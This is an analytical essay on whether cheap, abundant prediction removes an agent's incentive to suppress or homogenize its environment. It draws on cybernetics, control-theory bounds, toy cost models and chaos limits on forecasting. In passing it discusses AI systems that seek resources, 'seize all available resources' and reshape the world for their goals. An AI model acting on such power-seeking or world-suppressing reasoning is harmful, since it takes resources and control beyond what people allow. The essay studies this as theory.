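# Whether abundant predictive capacity removes the incentive to homogenize the world

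## The case for simplifying the world, and the reply from abundant computation

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about a result, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. Staying in existence and having more resources make almost any goal easier to reach, so many writers on AI risk expect capable AI systems to seek both. A simpler environment may be another such intermediate goal, though a less familiar one.

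The argument for simplifying the world starts from disturbances, meaning anything in the environment that can push an outcome away from what an agent wants. An agent can anticipate disturbances, which requires predictive capacity (sensing, data and models as well as computation). Or it can suppress them by changing the environment so that fewer kinds arise. Suppression reduces variety, the number of distinguishable states that something can take, counted directly or in bits (eight states make three bits). When suppression is broad and lastingly reduces the environment's variety, the result is homogenization. If agents simplify their surroundings because predictive capacity is scarce, we would expect them to stop once it is abundant, but whether they do depends largely on whether scarcity was their only reason.

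*Simplifying the environment*, a 2016 blog post by Kaj Sotala, proposes simplifying one's environment as a new convergent instrumental goal. Sotala argues that the more interacting components an environment has, the harder it is to predict. Go is harder than chess because it allows more moves and because a single stone can change the game in ways that are hard to foresee. An agent can navigate a simpler environment "using fewer computational resources", so Sotala classes the new goal as part of two older ones, improving one's own thinking and acquiring resources. On this account, the agent values simplicity only because it reduces the computation it needs.

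His examples come mostly from human life. People construct buildings with stable indoor "weather". Programmers stack layers of abstraction, each hiding the details of the one below, so that they only have to think about a few things at a time. People buy insurance to remove unpredictable swings in their finances, sometimes knowing that the policy will on average cost them money. He also cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which he said gave away points to simplify the tree of possible continuations. He allowed for exceptions, such as contests in which an agent gains by complicating matters for an opponent, and warned that destructive action can make a world harder to understand.

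Two of the examples, including AlphaGo, are weak. When a commenter asked whether anyone had observed AlphaGo trading points for lower variance, Sotala replied that he had seen people explain the program's narrow wins this way but had no source suitable for formal citation. The narrow wins also have a more ordinary explanation. DeepMind trained the program to win, with no bonus for a larger margin, so a half-point win counted as much as a rout. Giving up points for a safer win therefore made sense however much the program could compute.

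The same commenter objected that insurance is plain risk aversion. Each further unit of wealth adds less to a person's well-being than the last, so a policy can lower expected wealth and still leave its holder better off. Take someone with 100 units of wealth, a one-in-ten chance of losing 64 of them in a fire, and a level of satisfaction equal to the square root of wealth. The expected loss is 6.4 units. Without insurance the expected satisfaction is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. With a policy that costs 7 units it is the square root of 93, about 9.64. The buyer has worked out the odds perfectly and still pays more than the expected loss. Sotala conceded the point, and it matters beyond the one example, because it supplies a reason for wanting less variation that has nothing to do with the price of computation. (Foresight of the fire itself, as opposed to its probability, would of course make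 the policy pointless.)

### Stabilized environments

The idea has an older and more careful form in research on planning. Planning programs search through possible sequences of actions, and the search grows quickly with the number of conditions that might hold. Researchers usually hoped that an agent would discover regularities in its surroundings and exploit them. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, pointed out that an agent that stays in one place for a long time can also create and maintain regularities. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, had already asked what it would mean for an agent to impose order on a domain to make its own learning more effective, and what the agent gives up by doing so.

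Hammond, Converse and Grass (1995), in *The stabilization of environments*, which Sotala drew on, sorted such stability into six kinds. Stability of location means putting glasses back in the same cupboard, and stability of schedule means having dinner at the same hour. For stability of resource availability, people keep a stock of whatever their routine plans use up. For stability of satisfaction, they cluster unrelated errands, such as checking the mail on the way into the building. Stability of plan use means reusing a plan that fits most cases, as when a traveller flies in as late as possible for nearly every conference and leaves late on the last day. Stability of cues means keeping reminders in view, such as a paper left on the desk where its reader will see it in the morning. In cognitive science, Kirsh (1995), in *The Intelligent Use of Space*, classified the ways people arrange objects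 to simplify choice and perception and reduce the computation they must do in their heads.

Most of this fits the idea that simplifying the world saves computation. Hammond, Converse and Grass say that fixed points in a schedule reduce the size of the problem space that a planner has to search. Resource availability fits less well. A full larder saves the cook from wondering whether there is any flour, but it also provides the flour, so a cook who could foresee every shortage would still want the larder.

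### The reply, in premises

The reply from abundant computation takes Sotala's reason at its word and turns it round:

1. The incentive to simplify the world comes from scarce computation.
2. A system with vast computation does not suffer from that scarcity.
3. Such a system would therefore rather model the world's variety than reduce it.

The conclusion that the system will prefer modelling variety to suppressing it doesn't follow from the premises. They show at most that the system has lost a reason to simplify the world, which doesn't give it a reason to preserve variety. The argument also needs the premise that suppressing variety takes effort or deprives the system of something useful, which is plausible in most cases.

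The first premise also has to mean that scarce computation is the only source of the incentive to homogenize the world, or at least the only large one. The insurance buyer and the cook with the full larder are two household counterexamples.

In the second premise, "vast" has to mean vast relative to the task. A system with a thousand times more computation will run short again if it takes on problems a million times harder. The thesis that agents seek resources gives some reason to expect them to take on larger tasks as their resources grow.

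The step from the second premise to the conclusion depends on two further, unstated conditions. First, computation must be convertible into knowledge of the disturbances, so the system must be limited only by computation, never by data. Second, that knowledge must be convertible into control, so the system must have an effective response to each disturbance it foresees. A shopkeeper who knows to the minute when a flood will arrive but has no sandbags cannot keep the water out. An exact result about these two conditions predates the field of AI.

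### The law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the standard early textbook of the science of control and communication, treated regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. The environment picks a row. The regulator, an agent or device that tries to keep outcomes within a wanted range, sees the row and responds by picking a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome.

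| | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | b | **a** | c |
| Disturbance 2 | **a** | c | b |
| Disturbance 3 | c | b | **a** |

Suppose the regulator's target is the outcome *a*. It can get *a* every time by responding to 1 with β, to 2 with α and to 3 with γ. It could force *b* or *c* every time just as easily.

Suppose the three disturbances are equally likely and the regulator is impaired in one of two ways. In the first case, it has all its responses, but its sensor cannot distinguish 2 from 3. It plays β against 1 and must use a single response for the other two. If it uses α, it gets *a* against 2 and *c* against 3. In the second case, its sensor is perfect but it lacks response γ, so it handles 1 and 2 but can get only *b* or *c* against 3. Both regulators succeed two times in three, so the missing knowledge and the missing response reduce success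 equally.

The general rule concerns tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice, so a regulator that gives the same response to two disturbances gets two different outcomes. With *c* columns, an outcome can therefore appear in at most *c* rows. If the table has *r* rows, even the best regulator is left with at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. For example, nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three outcomes. Measured in bits, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. This is the law of requisite variety, for which Ashby's slogan was "variety can destroy variety".

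Counting states ignores the fact that some disturbances are commoner than others. Entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, takes account of that: it is the average number of bits needed to specify which state occurs, and it equals the variety in bits when all states are equally likely. Write H(X) for the entropy of X, H(X | Y) for the uncertainty about X that remains on average when one knows Y, and I(X; Y) for the difference between them, the information that Y carries about X. The law becomes

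H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − I(response; disturbance).

The derivation takes three steps. First, knowing the response cannot on average increase uncertainty about the outcome, so H(outcome) ≥ H(outcome | response). Second, the counterpart of the condition on the columns is that the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance once the response is fixed, so H(outcome | response) ≥ H(disturbance | response). Third, H(disturbance | response) equals H(disturbance) − I(response; disturbance) by definition. Ashby wrote the same inequality with the information term split into two entropies.

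That last term covers everything the regulator can achieve by reacting, and it has two upper limits. It cannot exceed the entropy of the responses, which in turn cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of responses available. It also cannot exceed the information about the disturbance in what the regulator has observed, because processing a record cannot add information about the world to it. In the three-row game, the disturbance carries 1.58 bits and each damaged regulator gets 0.92 bits of that into its response, so its uncertainty about the outcome must be at least 0.67 bits. Its actual uncertainty is 0.92 bits, since a lower bound cannot always be reached. *Law of Requisite Variety*, a dictionary entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, presents the two limits as two readings of the law, one about the information available for selecting an action and the other about the variety in the regulator.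 More variety does not make up for missing information, or the reverse. A companion entry, *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, notes that having more actions makes it harder to pick the right one. It links the need for knowledge to a later theorem, which holds that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates.

A regulator uses computation to choose a response to what it has observed. If it computes badly, it wastes information it already holds, and unlimited computation alone can at most eliminate that waste. One of Ashby's exercises illustrates this limit. A general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, for a total of ten million. His intelligence reaches him through ten signallers, each of whom sends 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at two bits a letter, for a total of 576,000 bits. He can dictate orders at 500 bits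 a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits. However intelligent he is, he would miss more than nine tenths of what the enemy does.

The exercise somewhat understates the value of intelligence, because it assumes that the enemy has no habits. Real armies have habits, and a general who has worked them out needs his signallers to report only departures from them. More thinking helps to the extent that there are such patterns to find, and a system that has barely begun to exploit its data may gain enormously. The reply from abundant computation is therefore strong for an agent that can already observe and do a great deal and is limited by how much it can think, but weak for one that lacks data or anything useful to do with them.

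Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law "a limited tautology" and warned that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook ways of building an effective controller. Ashby would probably have accepted the label, since he wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment and is a statement about possible arrangements in a rectangular table. The law should be used the same way here. We can't infer from it what an agent will prefer. It rules out certain combinations, such as a varied world with an ignorant regulator and a steady outcome, but leaves open how the agent avoids them.

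### Three ways to keep an outcome steady

An agent that wants H(outcome) to be small can raise the information term by learning more about the disturbances and acquiring more responses to them, which is informed response. It can also lower H(disturbance), which is suppression. In the three-row game, a regulator that eliminates disturbance 3 no longer needs response γ. If it also eliminates disturbance 2, it can always play β and needs neither a sensor nor a model.

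The remaining way is buffering, which absorbs disturbances passively, as a thick wall or a stockpile does, without identifying them. In the table it shows up as repeated entries in a column. Ashby gave a second table, with five disturbances, in which a regulator that answers α to everything meets only three outcomes, because three of the disturbances lead to the same result. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, write this absorption as a constant K, which one subtracts along with the regulator's contribution:

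H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − I(response; disturbance) − K.

They add that the popular version of the law, under which a controller needs at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it, is false because it leaves out K. Their example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements. These two actions are enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a quite complex environment, because moving somewhere else solves a great many different problems.

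Ashby compared two kinds of defence. A tortoise's shell reduces a wide range of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside, while a fencer without armour watches his opponent closely and parries. Neither defence reduces the variety of possible attacks. The tortoise matters more to the argument about computation because it shows that an agent with too little computation to predict can protect itself without simplifying the world. The late-flying conference traveller does the same. His plan suits almost any programme, so he need not read it, and the conferences stay as varied as before. Scarce computation gives an agent a reason to stop relying on informed response. Whether it then suppresses variety in the world or buffers itself against it depends on which works and which takes fewer resources.

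The British management theorist Stafford Beer, who applied the law to running firms and governments, described the same choice as amplifying or attenuating variety. Managers face more variety than they can match. They can amplify their own, through more staff, better information or wider discretion for the people on the spot, or they can attenuate the variety they face. Attenuation covers two different acts. A manager who asks for a monthly average instead of a thousand daily figures reduces the variety he sees, but the days themselves still vary as much as before. A manager who makes every branch sell the same goods in the same way reduces the variety of the branches, and only this is suppression in the sense used here.

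### Steady outcomes and uniform environments

All three methods aim at low variety in the outcome, but the law does not require low variety in the environment. Ashby imagined a buyer who tests two thermostatically controlled water-baths for a day against similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose temperature record shows no trace of the draughts and cold objects it was exposed to. In other cases, keeping one quantity steady requires something else to move. A searchlight that follows an aircraft accurately swings through a great range of angles to keep the angle between beam and aircraft at zero. A driver on a winding lane keeps his distance from the verge almost constant by turning the wheel the whole time, without straightening the lane.

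Seen this way, most of Sotala's examples concern steady outcomes and leave the environment about as varied as before. Heating a building is not meant to change the climate outside. Insuring a street does not reduce the kinds of fire that can occur there, and a programmer's layer of abstraction leaves the lower levels as intricate as they were. The AlphaGo move is the clearest case of an agent removing possibilities from the environment itself, but nobody could document that example. The household habits in Hammond, Converse and Grass do reduce variety in the world, though only on the scale of a cupboard or a sock drawer. This does not refute the proposal, since the same reasoning could lead an agent with wider reach to do more. But the examples are evidence only of a drive towards steady conditions where the agent acts, which is much weaker than a drive to homogenize.

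Whether an agent can hold an outcome steady without making its environment uniform depends on how much of the world its goal covers. For an agent that wants one room at 20 degrees, the weather is a disturbance that it can offset with a heater. For an agent that wants 20 degrees everywhere, the weather is the outcome, so the agent has to make the climate uniform. More computation would not remove this incentive, because the agent is not homogenizing the climate to save computation.

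## How cheaper prediction changes the balance between modelling and suppressing

Most agents want something narrow, such as one comfortable room or one good harvest, rather than the same temperature everywhere. They can secure it by predicting what will disturb it or by removing things that could. How much they do of each depends on how much each achieves and what resources it requires. Information theory has an exact result about how much a bit of knowledge can achieve, but very few about the resources required. The argument from abundant computation is about those resources.

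### What a bit of knowledge achieves

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared controllers that look before they act with controllers that don't. An open-loop controller acts without information about the current state of the system, as a handbrake does. A closed-loop controller measures the state and chooses its action accordingly. Both aim to reduce uncertainty about where the system ends up. Write X for the state before the controller acts, X′ for the state afterwards and C for the action. The entropy reduction ΔH is H(X) − H(X′), and the result is

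ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C).

The left side is what a controller with a sensor achieves. ΔH(open) is the most that a controller could achieve by acting without observing the state. I(X; C) is the information that the action carries about the state, so it counts only what the controller both learned and used. Each bit of this information raises the upper limit by one bit. The law of requisite variety has the same kind of information term but no baseline for uninformed action.

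In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, a controller can flip or leave alone a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Without a sensor it can't reduce the uncertainty, because the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not it is flipped, so ΔH(open) is zero. With a perfect sensor, the controller flips the bit only when it reads 1, so the bit always ends at 0. The controller gains one bit of information and removes one bit of uncertainty. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd later let the sensor make errors. If it misreads the bit 11 per cent of the time, for example, the reading carries half a bit of information and the controller removes half a bit of uncertainty. They also noted that an action that sets the bit to 0 whatever its value would need no information. A controller with that action has a ΔH(open) of one bit.

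The proof in the longer paper starts with the occasions on which the closed-loop controller chooses some action *c*. On those occasions it does exactly what an open-loop controller would do with the same action, so it cannot remove more than ΔH(open) of the uncertainty that remains once *c* is given, and H(X′ | c) ≥ H(X | c) − ΔH(open). Averaging over the actions gives H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − ΔH(open). Not knowing which action the controller took cannot reduce uncertainty about the result, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | C). Subtracting H(X′) from H(X) then gives the bound, because H(X) − H(X | C) is I(X; C).

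The blog post *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* uses a guessing game to show that an agent does not always get one bit of control for each bit it learns. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and the player enters a string. The output is 00000 if the two match and the computer's string if they differ. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. The best blind guess leaves 4.94 bits of uncertainty out of five. Seeing the first bit before guessing can lower that to 4.85, seeing four bits can lower it to 2.83, and seeing all five can lower it to zero. The fifth bit therefore removes more uncertainty than the other four combined. This is consistent with the bound, which limits only the total reduction. A blind guess can remove at most one bit from any starting position, so five bits of knowledge could remove up to six, and here they remove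 five. But an agent in this position gets little from a mostly complete model, and may do better to finish the model or put its effort elsewhere.

The words "from any starting position" matter. *Proof Explained*, the sequel to that post, changes the game so that a wrong guess turns the output into a random string other than 00000. Suppose the computer picked one of two equally likely strings, and the player knows which two. A player who learns which one it picked gains one bit of information and can make the output certain. The best blind guess is right half the time and leaves 3.48 bits of uncertainty, more than there was at the start. Compared with acting blindly in the same situation, one bit of knowledge is worth 3.48 bits of control. The bound holds only because its baseline is the best blind result over all starting positions, which is zero in this game. Information can therefore be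 worth much more than the bound seems to suggest when mistaken actions make things worse.

In other systems, each bit of information a controller gains does remove one bit of uncertainty. In their longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd describe a controller that measures how far an object is from its target and moves it back by that distance. If the object lies somewhere within a 16-centimetre range and the controller can measure to the nearest centimetre, it learns four bits and shrinks the range to one centimetre, which removes four bits of uncertainty. They also consider noisy measurements. When the noise in the measurement varies as much as the quantity being measured, the reading carries half a bit of information, but a controller that corrects for the full reading removes no uncertainty. A controller that corrects for half the reading removes half a bit. As with Ashby's regulators, better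 computation can only help the controller use information it would otherwise waste.

### What the bound leaves open

Like the law of requisite variety, the bound applies to the outcome, not the wider environment. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates this with ways of blocking out noise. Earplugs work blindly, using no information about the sound, while noise-cancelling headphones measure the incoming wave and produce its inverse. Closing the street outside to traffic would also work blindly, but it is the only one of the three that would count as suppression. ΔH(open) therefore combines buffering with suppression, so a large value does not indicate homogenization. Suppression can also be informed, because an agent can use what it knows about a disturbance to prevent it.

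A controller can also score well on the bound's measure by making a bad result certain. Touchette and Lloyd wrote that the ability to limit entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. In the longer paper, they added that a designer might prefer to minimize something else, such as energy consumption or the distance from a target.

Most importantly, the bound doesn't measure the resources a controller needs to learn a bit or to press a reset button. The closest measure in this literature is Landauer's principle, which *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) uses in its review of the field. Erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least k·T·ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. This minimum applies to both methods. Resetting an unknown bit erases it. A controller that measures the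 bit and flips it if necessary holds a copy in its own memory, and must erase the copy before it can use that memory again. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* makes a similar comparison: an agent that orders part of the world can release waste heat, or it can measure that part and move the entropy into its own memory. At the physical minimum, then, neither method needs less energy than the other. Any difference comes from the sensors, chips and bulldozers that real agents need, all of which use vastly more energy than the minimum.

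There is also no general rule for how much success a given amount of information brings. Cao and Feito reported bounds for a microscopic device that switches a force on and off to push particles in one direction. The extra power the device can gain from information grows at most in proportion to the amount of information, but the extra speed grows at most with the square root of that amount, so doubling the limit on extra speed takes four times the information. They also stressed that when a controller acts repeatedly, only new information counts. A thermometer read every second, for example, mostly gives the same reading again. They concluded that there was still no complete theory connecting information with performance.

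### An illustration with prices

To see how prices affect the choice, we have to assume some. The following example is an illustration with invented costs, and it leaves buffering out. An agent faces four bits of disturbance, which is sixteen equally likely kinds. It must cover them with *m* bits of modelling and *s* bits of suppression, so m + s = 4, and it has a response to whatever it foresees. Its total cost is

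a·m²/2 + b·s²/2.

The number *a* sets the price of modelling, and *b* sets the price of suppression. The squares mean that each further bit costs more than the last, as it would if the agent began with the most obvious regularities to learn and the easiest disturbances to remove. The cheapest combination is the one at which a little more modelling would cost as much as a little more suppression. Those marginal costs are a·m and b·s, and setting them equal gives

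s = 4a/(a + b).

With *b* fixed at 1, an agent whose modelling coefficient *a* is also 1 suppresses two bits, which reduces the sixteen kinds of disturbance to four. When *a* falls to 0.1, the agent suppresses only 0.36 bits, which leaves the equivalent of about twelve kinds. When *a* is 0.01, it suppresses 0.04 bits and leaves the world almost as varied as it was. Suppression reaches zero only when *a* is zero, which Landauer's principle rules out, but it becomes negligible well before that.

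That last trace of suppression remains only because the costs are squared, which makes the first small amount of suppression cost almost nothing. Many real measures, such as dams and laws, have a significant cost from the start. Suppose that suppression costs a further 0.4 for every bit. Then the best *s* is (4a − 0.4)/(a + 1), which falls to zero once *a* drops to 0.1. The incentive to suppress then disappears altogether at a modelling cost the agent could actually reach. We can't tell whether some suppression would remain without knowing what the first small amount costs.

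In both versions modelling and suppression are substitutes, so when one gets cheaper, demand for the other falls. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have analysed AI in these terms, as a fall in the price of prediction. Their 2022 paper, *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection*, describes an organization that cannot predict and therefore follows a rule, always taking the same action. It relies on risk management to limit the damage when the rule fits badly. Better prediction lets it choose an action to suit the predicted state, and it may then drop some of the risk management.

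*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives a similar example from medicine. A physician has a scan that might show a tumour and must decide whether to order an invasive examination. The examination is costly but is the safe choice, since it identifies a cancer with certainty and can remove it. A machine that reads scans better gives physicians more confidence to forgo the examination, so the paper predicts fewer examinations. This result comes from a model rather than a count of examinations, and neither a biopsy nor an insurance policy makes the world more uniform. Still, the example is good support for the idea that agents give up blanket precautions when they can predict what will happen.

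The 2022 paper also found that existing processes can hold back the adoption of AI, and something similar may be true of suppression. A warehouse with level floors, identical shelves and boxes of one size has little variation left for a better forecaster to predict. In the example, an agent that has permanently removed two bits of disturbance will not put them back when modelling becomes easy, and will only model the other two with less effort. Homogenization is lasting by definition, so whether abundant computation prevents it may depend on how early that computation arrives.

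### When better models make suppression cheaper

The discussion so far has held the cost of suppression fixed while modelling became cheaper, but knowledge can make suppression cheaper too. An agent that does not know which disturbances matter, or where they begin, has to act on everything. If it knows which pond the mosquitoes breed in, it can treat that pond and leave the rest of the county alone. Modelling and suppression may then become complements.

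*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, a 2016 Digitopoly blog post, describes human judgement as a complement to machine prediction. Cheaper machine prediction lowers the value of human prediction, which it can replace, but raises the value of judgement, such as weighing the risks and side effects of a treatment. In medicine, when diagnosis costs less, physicians make more diagnoses, and each one requires judgement. If the response to a diagnosis is suppression, cheaper diagnosis can lead to more suppression.

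The illustration can include this by making the effort of suppression, b, depend on the effort of modelling, a, so that b = 0.05 + 10a². No model can reduce the 0.05, but the rest shrinks quickly as models improve. The table shows how many of the same four bits the agent chooses to suppress.

| Price of modelling, *a* | Suppression if *b* stays at 1 | *b* if models help | Suppression if models help |
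|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 10.05 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 1.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.051 | 0.66 |

With a fixed *b*, suppression falls steadily as *a* falls. When *b* is linked to *a*, suppression first rises more than fourfold, peaking at about 1.66 bits when *a* is near 0.07, and then falls. As *a* drops from 1 to 0.1, the agent does less modelling (2.4 bits instead of 3.64), although modelling has become ten times easier. Its models are more useful for choosing what to suppress than for coping with the variation it leaves in place.

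The rise and fall in suppression come entirely from the assumed curve. The agent shifts towards suppression whenever *b* (for suppression) falls by a larger percentage than *a* (for modelling). While the term 10a² dominates, a one per cent fall in *a* lowers *b* by almost two per cent, so the agent suppresses more. Once *b* is close to its floor of 0.05, only *a* keeps falling, and the agent suppresses less. Without the floor, suppression never declines as *a* falls. The agent suppresses 3.64 of the four bits at *a* = 0.01 and approaches all four as *a* goes to zero. If the floor stays but 10a replaces 10a², suppression never rises, going from 0.36 bits at *a* = 1 to 0.35 at *a* = 0.1 and 0.25 at *a* = 0.01.

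None of these curves is a forecast. They show that cheaper prediction can increase suppression without changing what the agent wants, and that the direction of the effect depends on a comparison that has to be made case by case. Cheaper targeted suppression also doesn't necessarily homogenize the world. Treating one pond instead of draining a marsh, for example, may leave the county more varied.

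### Does abundance remove the incentive?

In the illustration, defenders of the reply from abundant computation are right if *a* falls far enough and everything else stays the same. There are four reasons to doubt that everything else would stay the same.

The formula depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If modelling and suppression both come to need a tenth of the resources, the agent suppresses exactly as much as before. To predict the effect of abundant computation, we therefore also need to know how the resources needed for suppression will change. In the physical world, some of those needs are fixed. Warming a cubic metre of water by one degree takes about 4.2 million joules, and better software can't reduce that. At Landauer's minimum, the same energy would erase more than 10²⁷ bits. Today's computers use far more energy per operation than that minimum, so the energy needed for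 computation can still fall a long way. For weather, oceans and soil, this seems to me a strong reason to expect modelling to need less and less energy relative to suppression.

Easier prediction does much less to favour modelling variety over suppressing it where the variety consists of rules, software or habits, because suppressing these can take little effort. A company can reduce a program to one version by announcing that it is withdrawing the others.

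Even for an agent that owns a great deal of computation, running a forecast has an opportunity cost, which is the best other use of the same machines during that time. If a data centre is idle at night, its owner can run a weather model for the price of the electricity, but if every machine is booked, the owner has to turn a customer away to run it. There is some reason to expect capable agents to be in the second position, because an agent that always wants more resources has a use for those it already holds. In a paper quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI Blog*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that under very general assumptions intelligent rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources".

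A defender can reply that suppression also diverts resources, because energy and machinery have other uses too. And an agent with a modest goal soon runs out of valuable things to compute. If its next-best use of a processor is worth almost nothing, it gives up almost nothing by making a forecast, which is what abundance ought to mean. This reply is convincing for an agent that wants one room at 20 degrees, but less convincing for an agent whose projects expand with its means. With *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 1, an agent that takes on 22 bits of disturbance instead of four suppresses two bits, as many as it did when modelling took ten times the resources. But it models the other twenty, so the defender can still say that suppression has become a small part of what the agent does.

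Anyone with abundant computation usually has other resources too. Whoever can build and power enormous data centres probably has access to electricity, factories and construction equipment, which are also the means of suppression. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument also covers resources other than computation. So the fall in *a* that the argument from abundance relies on may come with a fall in *b*.

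However, an agent can have abundant computation but little power to change the world, as with a system that rents its computation and acts only by sending text. The defender can also point out that greater resources make suppression possible without making it attractive. When modelling and suppressing each take only a small share of an agent's resources, a small preference decides between them, and an agent that gains anything from variety will keep it. This answer is sound, but it depends on what the agent values, and the original argument was supposed to work without any assumption about that.

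Finally, a correct forecast can be useless, as it is for the shopkeeper without sandbags. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* gives two extreme cases. If no action affects the outcome, an agent that knows everything does no better than a blind one. And a player in the guessing game who sees all five bits but always enters the opposite string never makes a match, so the full five bits of uncertainty remain and the player does worse than the best blind guesser. Information can also be worthless because the choice is too easy. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, observe that a prediction has little value to someone who has learned that one action is best in every state. For example, a driver who always wears a seat belt does not need a crash forecast to decide whether to wear it.

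Computation helps to find responses as well as make forecasts. A week's warning of a flood gives a shopkeeper time to buy sandbags, move the stock upstairs or open somewhere else, and a better planner would think of more options. In their 2019 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only humans could determine which action is best in each state, because the payoffs were human ones. An AI system pursuing its own goal may not face that restriction. But a planner that searches widely for responses to a flood will also find the option of damming the river, and it can use a good model of the river to decide where to build. More computation therefore adds both responses that leave the world's variety intact and responses that reduce it. These responses also depend on having a forecast, and some disturbances can't be predicted with any amount of computation.

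## What prediction costs, and where chaos stops it

To forecast a disturbance, an agent has to measure the present state of the world, learn how that state changes, and run the resulting model forward faster than events unfold. Extra computation helps mostly with learning and running the model, as weather forecasting shows.

Traditional weather models solve the equations of physics on a global grid, which takes a supercomputer. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced a machine-learned model from Google DeepMind that forecasts hundreds of variables worldwide over ten days in under a minute. The model learned from decades of past weather data, which forecasters can't use directly to improve traditional models. On 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, it beat the most accurate operational systems that issue a single forecast. The computation done in training lets it produce each later forecast with very little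 more.

More computing power does not add thermometers in remote places such as the middle of the Pacific. It does help a little with measurement, because forecasters estimate conditions between instruments by combining new readings with the latest forecast, and a better model improves those estimates. But where readings are sparse, the model's errors carry over into the estimates.

### The prediction horizon

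In some systems even better instruments soon stop helping much. A system is chaotic if its motion is deterministic but small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate of that growth. A forecaster who starts with a small error e₀ has, after a time t, an error of about

e(t) = e₀ · exp(λt).

The forecast is useful until e(t) reaches the largest error the user can tolerate. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

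T ≈ (1/λ) · ln(tolerable error / initial error).

The error doubles every (ln 2)/λ, so the forecast horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings it takes the initial error to reach the tolerable size. Suppose errors double every two days and start at a thousandth of the tolerable size. Growing a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, so the forecast lasts about 20 days. Measuring a million times more precisely adds about 20 doublings, or 40 days, and extending the forecast by 40 more days would require another millionfold improvement in precision. Adding one binary digit of precision to every variable that matters extends the forecast by two days.

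Faults in the model, such as rounding or a coarse grid, add new error throughout the run. If they add it at a steady rate m, then de/dt = λe + m, and the error soon grows as if the initial error had been e₀ + m/λ. More computation can reduce m/λ, but e₀ depends on the instruments. When the two terms are equal, a perfect model halves their sum and extends the forecast by one doubling time, which is two days in the example. When m/λ is 999 times larger than e₀, a perfect model extends it by 20 days. A forecaster therefore gains less from more computation as the model improves.

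*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a case where the forecaster has a perfect model. A ball bounces without friction between three disks with a radius of 2 centimetres, set 5 centimetres apart. Two nearly identical paths leave a round disk at slightly different angles and separate on the way to the next one, so each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least 2 × 5/2 = 5. If the forecaster knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is 2.4 centimetres, and the ball might miss the next disk. With a camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre, the forecaster can predict three bounces, and making the camera a million times more precise adds fewer than nine more.

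Heninger set the minimum uncertainty in the ball's position at the width of an atom, partly because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing a position more precisely makes the velocity less certain. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle alone would allow a far smaller uncertainty, about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. The jitter of atoms in the ball and the disks is a better reason for his figure. But the correction hardly matters, because knowing the position ten million times more precisely would make only about ten more bounces predictable.

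### Why Lorenz expected a fixed limit

In the atmosphere, the time a forecast error takes to double depends on the scale being forecast. Large-scale circulation models gave an estimate of about five days, according to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026), but for structures the size of a thunderstorm the doubling time is a few minutes. If the error kept doubling every ten minutes, a forecast that started with a thousandth of the tolerable error would last 100 minutes. Real forecasts last much longer, because the error in a thunderstorm stops growing once the forecast has the whole storm wrong. The physics review *Predictability* makes the same point about turbulence, where the large-scale flow can be predictable for a long time even when the Lyapunov exponent is large.

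When a forecast puts a storm in the wrong place, it also gets the surrounding winds wrong, and the error spreads to larger weather systems. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz built on this in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), proposing that observers could not tell certain deterministic fluids from indeterministic ones. Two states that differed only by a small observational error would become very different, and reducing that error could delay this only up to a limit.

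A standard property of turbulence is that an eddy half as large turns over in about 0.63 (2^(−2/3)) of the time. An error at one scale spoils the forecast at the next larger scale in roughly one turnover. Suppose, for illustration, that the last step, to the largest scale, takes five days. The step before it then takes 3.1 days, the one before that 2.0, and so on. Each time a forecaster halves the size of the smallest features observed, the forecast gains only one more step, shorter than the last. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* explains that the sum of these steps converges, so the forecast range has a finite limit. The table compares this with a system that has a constant doubling time.

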